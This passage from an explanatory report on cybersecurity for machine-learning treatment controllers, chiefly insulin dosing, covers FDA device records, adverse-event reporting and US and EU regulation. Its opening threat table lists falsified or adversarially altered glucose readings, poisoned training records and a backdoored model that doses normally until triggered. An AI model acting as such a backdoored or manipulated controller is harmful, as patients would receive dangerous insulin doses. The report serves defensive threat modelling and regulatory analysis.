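| Glucose readings, shifted, frozen or replayed | In use | Little or none | Too much or too little insulin | The patient, with a fingerstick test |
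| Glucose readings, changed slightly to mislead the model | In use | White-box, or black-box with a substitute model | A dose error out of proportion to the change | A monitor that compares the model with a simple controller |
| Meal and insulin entries | In use | Little or none | Doses for food not eaten, or repeated doses | The patient, by checking the entries against the pump's record |
| Training records and rewards | Training and updates | The data, but not always the model | Wrong doses for many patients | The developer, by checking samples against the original records |
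| Model with a backdoor | Training and updates | Control of the training or its data | Normal doses until the trigger appears | Perhaps nobody beforehand; a shield may limit the dose |
| Records used for evaluation | Before release | The policy and the evaluation method | An unsafe controller appears safe | An independent evaluator with other data |
| Commands to the pump | In use | None | A dose the controller did not choose | The pump, if it authenticates commands |
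| Shield settings | Set-up and use | None | The shield permits a dangerous dose | A clinician who reviews the settings |
| Screens and alarms | In use | None | Nobody intervenes, or someone overrides a correct dose | A second person with a separate measurement |

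## What device records show and what regulators require

The FDA keeps two sets of public records that give some idea of how far these threats extend beyond the laboratory: summaries that manufacturers file before they sell a device, and reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths once the device is in use.

### How researchers judged devices from documents

Mitra and colleagues report that 11 of 15 authorized devices with machine learning were open to false data injection, with possible results ranging from loss of vision to death. Nobody attacked any of the 15. The method comes from the 2024 study by Elnawawy and colleagues, who examined the public documents for 20 devices in four steps:

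1. They looked up the device's learning method, or guessed it from the device's task if the manufacturer had not disclosed it.
2. They searched for a published attack on that method.
3. They estimated the worst result of a wrong output.
4. They listed the sensors, cameras and links that work with the device and searched for known flaws in them.

The 11 appear to be the devices for which Mitra and colleagues cite a specific published flaw. For the other four, which include a blood glucose system, they list only a general route such as Bluetooth or the internet.

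Parts of this analysis are weak. The learning method is a guess for seven of the 15 devices. The two papers also classify d-Nav differently, with the earlier one listing it as using neural networks trained on past data and the later one as using reinforcement learning. Some of the flaws have little connection to the device. For a monitor that surgeons use during spinal operations, the team cites a flaw in a Sony camera and an infrared attack from a study of self-driving vehicles. Elnawawy and colleagues caution that a published attack points to a potential risk but does not prove that a particular device is vulnerable. The 11 devices therefore deserve a closer look, but the analysis does not establish that an attacker could mislead them.

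### What a public summary leaves out

Mitra and colleagues found that the public summaries for over 65% of authorized devices with machine learning described either no security assessment or one the researchers considered inadequate. No summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014, the year the FDA issued its first final guidance on premarket security. Mentions have become more common since.

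The 65% figure includes both cases where no security assessment was stated and cases where the team considered the method poor. The team's standard is strict, because it considers most existing methods unsuitable for connected systems. The 2024 study reports the two groups separately for its smaller sample, in which 11 of 20 devices had no stated security assessment.

When a device's public records don't describe a security evaluation, that is weak evidence that the manufacturer didn't perform one. The public databases contain only information that the FDA can release, and summaries have no standard format. A detailed threat model may also contain trade secrets, and it would help an attacker find weaknesses. Elnawawy and colleagues therefore overreach in concluding that many manufacturers perform no security evaluation.

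The records are also old. Of the 15 devices that Mitra and colleagues listed, 14 received authorization before US law required manufacturers to submit security information. A similar count of devices authorized since then would be much more informative about current practice.

### Why injury reports cannot identify an attack

Mitra and colleagues cite an analysis in which over 80% of adverse events with learning-based devices involved data acquisition, the step in which a device takes in a scan, heart trace or other measurement. False data injection also happens at this step.

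Devices took in wrong data in only 15 of the 266 events in the analysis, or about 6%. In 203 events, the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical faults and other breakdowns. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events.

In their own search, Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 reports from 2015 to 2024, of which about 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. In one example, the Dario glucose meter gave inconsistent, high readings that did not match those from other meters or a hospital. A faulty meter and an attacker trying to cause an insulin overdose would produce the same complaint.

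To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the device, its logs and ideally a record of its messages. The reports often lack much simpler information. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about devices with machine learning. Every report lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked the date, and 73% lacked any record of whether the person reporting was a health professional. One Dario user refused to help the company troubleshoot, so it had too little information to investigate.

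Even the most serious reports can be mislabeled. Two of the 943 reports were filed as deaths, but one described the death as unrelated to the device, and the other gave no indication that the device was involved. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the events. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers of these devices may be unusually careful about reporting, rather than the devices being unusually dangerous.

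More detailed categories help only a little. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* uses 27 main categories of device problem, one of which covers software. A patient who sees a wrong glucose value usually cannot tell whether software, hardware or an intruder produced it.

### Has anyone attacked a patient's treatment?

These records cannot establish whether anyone has deliberately harmed a patient through a treatment controller. An attack could appear in the database as an unexplained high reading, or it might be missing because the patient recovered and never reported it.

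There is much better evidence of attacks on whole hospitals. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's current guidance for manufacturers, cites two examples. WannaCry, an outbreak of ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays), affected hospitals and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 attack forced a German hospital to divert patients. These incidents disrupted or delayed care, which can be as dangerous as a wrong dose, but they are not evidence that anyone falsified a controller's inputs.

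Most of the evidence on treatment devices is of weaknesses. Niu and Lam describe early experiments showing that researchers could command lethal insulin doses over unencrypted radio from at least 20 metres away. Mitra and colleagues found two recalls over possible unauthorized access to insulin pumps, one affecting more than 90,000 users and the other more than 64,000 pumps.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September 2026. Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software designed for testing defences, but the agency found that they were not exploiting any new weaknesses. It said established security practices still work, but organizations that neglect the basics now have less room for error.

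Security flaws are a particular problem for hospitals because medical devices typically get no routine security updates. Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notice which found that about 53% of connected devices in hospitals had known critical flaws. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the growing danger on flaws "tolerated for far too long" that attackers can now find and exploit at scale.

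However, more attacks overall do not necessarily mean more attacks on dosing. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. A criminal who wants a ransom has more to gain from locking a hospital's computers than from raising one patient's glucose reading by 60 mg/dL. Attacking a Bluetooth link also usually requires a person or device nearby.

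In the near term, hospitals should probably worry most about losing monitors, records and network connections. Losing them would put a heavy load on fallback controllers and staff even if the learned policy were untouched. In the longer term, AI agents could supply the expertise an attacker lacks, for example by building a substitute model and using it to compute false readings.

### What US law and guidance ask for

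Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to submissions for new devices since March 29, 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer has three main duties:

- submit a plan for handling security flaws that come to light after sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
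- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in the device, including those from other companies

The FDA's nonbinding guidance explains how to meet these duties and also covers devices with no network connection. The February 3, 2026 version made only minor changes, to match new quality management rules, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026).

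The FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers carry out threat modelling for the whole system, including other companies' devices, hospital networks and update servers, and state their assumptions. They should also consider risks from suppliers, maintenance and disposal. Manufacturers may choose their own method, such as STRIDE, but should explain the choice.

One unusually specific recommendation is that manufacturers should assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay messages. A manufacturer that follows this advice cannot justify accepting unauthenticated dose commands by arguing that hospitals keep outsiders off their networks.

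The FDA also considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents, so it asks how easily someone could exploit a flaw. This is sensible given the state of the adverse-event records, since a manufacturer that found no attacks in them might otherwise rate the risk as close to zero.

The amount of security work should grow with the risk. In the FDA's example, a simple unconnected thermometer may need few protections, but one used in a safety-critical control loop needs more. The same reasoning applies to a glucose sensor whose readings control a pump instead of only appearing on a screen.

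### The unfinished guidance on AI

The FDA's general security objectives apply to devices that contain AI, but its guidance specific to AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The FDA also wants to finalize its September draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices.

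According to Mitra and colleagues, the security risks in the AI draft include data poisoning, model evasion, model theft, data leaks, and bias or declining performance caused by an attacker. Evasion covers attacks such as those on the radiotherapy planner and the surgical robot.

Naming these threats is useful because a company that checks only passwords and software flaws could miss them. But naming an attack does not specify an adequate test for it. In the radiotherapy experiments, a poorly designed attack would have made a fragile controller look very safe. If a manufacturer reports that no evasion attack succeeded, a reviewer also needs to know which attacks it tried, how large the changes were and whether the attacker knew about the defences.

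### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation covers security as part of safety. Niu and Lam interpret its Annex I as requiring that devices not fail because of attacks. Taken literally, that standard is impossible to meet, and the FDA acknowledges that no device can be completely secure. The official EU guidance, MDCG 2019-16, explains how manufacturers can comply, but it is more general than the FDA's guidance.

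Under both systems, the manufacturer decides how to model threats and in how much depth, and the regulator may then review the work. Niu and Lam criticize both for lacking a formal, independent way to establish how well a product can withstand or recover from an attack. This gap is serious because a company that designs both the defence and the test can easily overlook the same attack in both.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is more explicit about learned models. Article 15 covers data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, and Article 14 requires human oversight that takes automation bias into account. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. The Act as adopted would apply them to such devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in 2025. Device law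 is therefore the more immediate obligation for a company selling an insulin controller in Europe in late 2026.

### What the rules leave to the manufacturer

The table combines the US and European documents, including the FDA's draft and the AI Act's later duties.

| Part of the treatment | What the rules address | What the manufacturer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Messages that someone alters, drops or replays; inputs designed to mislead a model | How to detect a false reading from a genuine sensor, and how strong the test attacks should be |
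| Rewards and training records | Risks from suppliers; data poisoning | Which records to check against the originals, and whether to use a certified defence |
| Safety shield | Unauthorized changes to software or settings | Whether the shield has a measurement of its own |
| Human supervisor | Availability of the device, information about its risks, and human oversight | How to show that people would notice a wrong dose in time |

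The rules are most concrete about messages, for which engineers already have standard protections, and leave more to judgement when the defence depends on medical knowledge. A pump maker could authenticate every command, list every software component and still build a shield that relies on the same glucose sensor as the learned model. Threat modelling helps because the maker should write down its assumption that the sensor is trustworthy, and a reviewer can then ask what happens to the patient if that assumption is wrong.

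Manufacturers may also be tempted to rely on the supervisor to manage the remaining risk. The FDA advises them to transfer a risk to users only after assessing it and explaining it properly, and to consider whether the user, who may be a patient, can manage it. Telling users to do a fingerstick test whenever a reading seems wrong may satisfy this advice for an alert adult, but not for a sleeping child.
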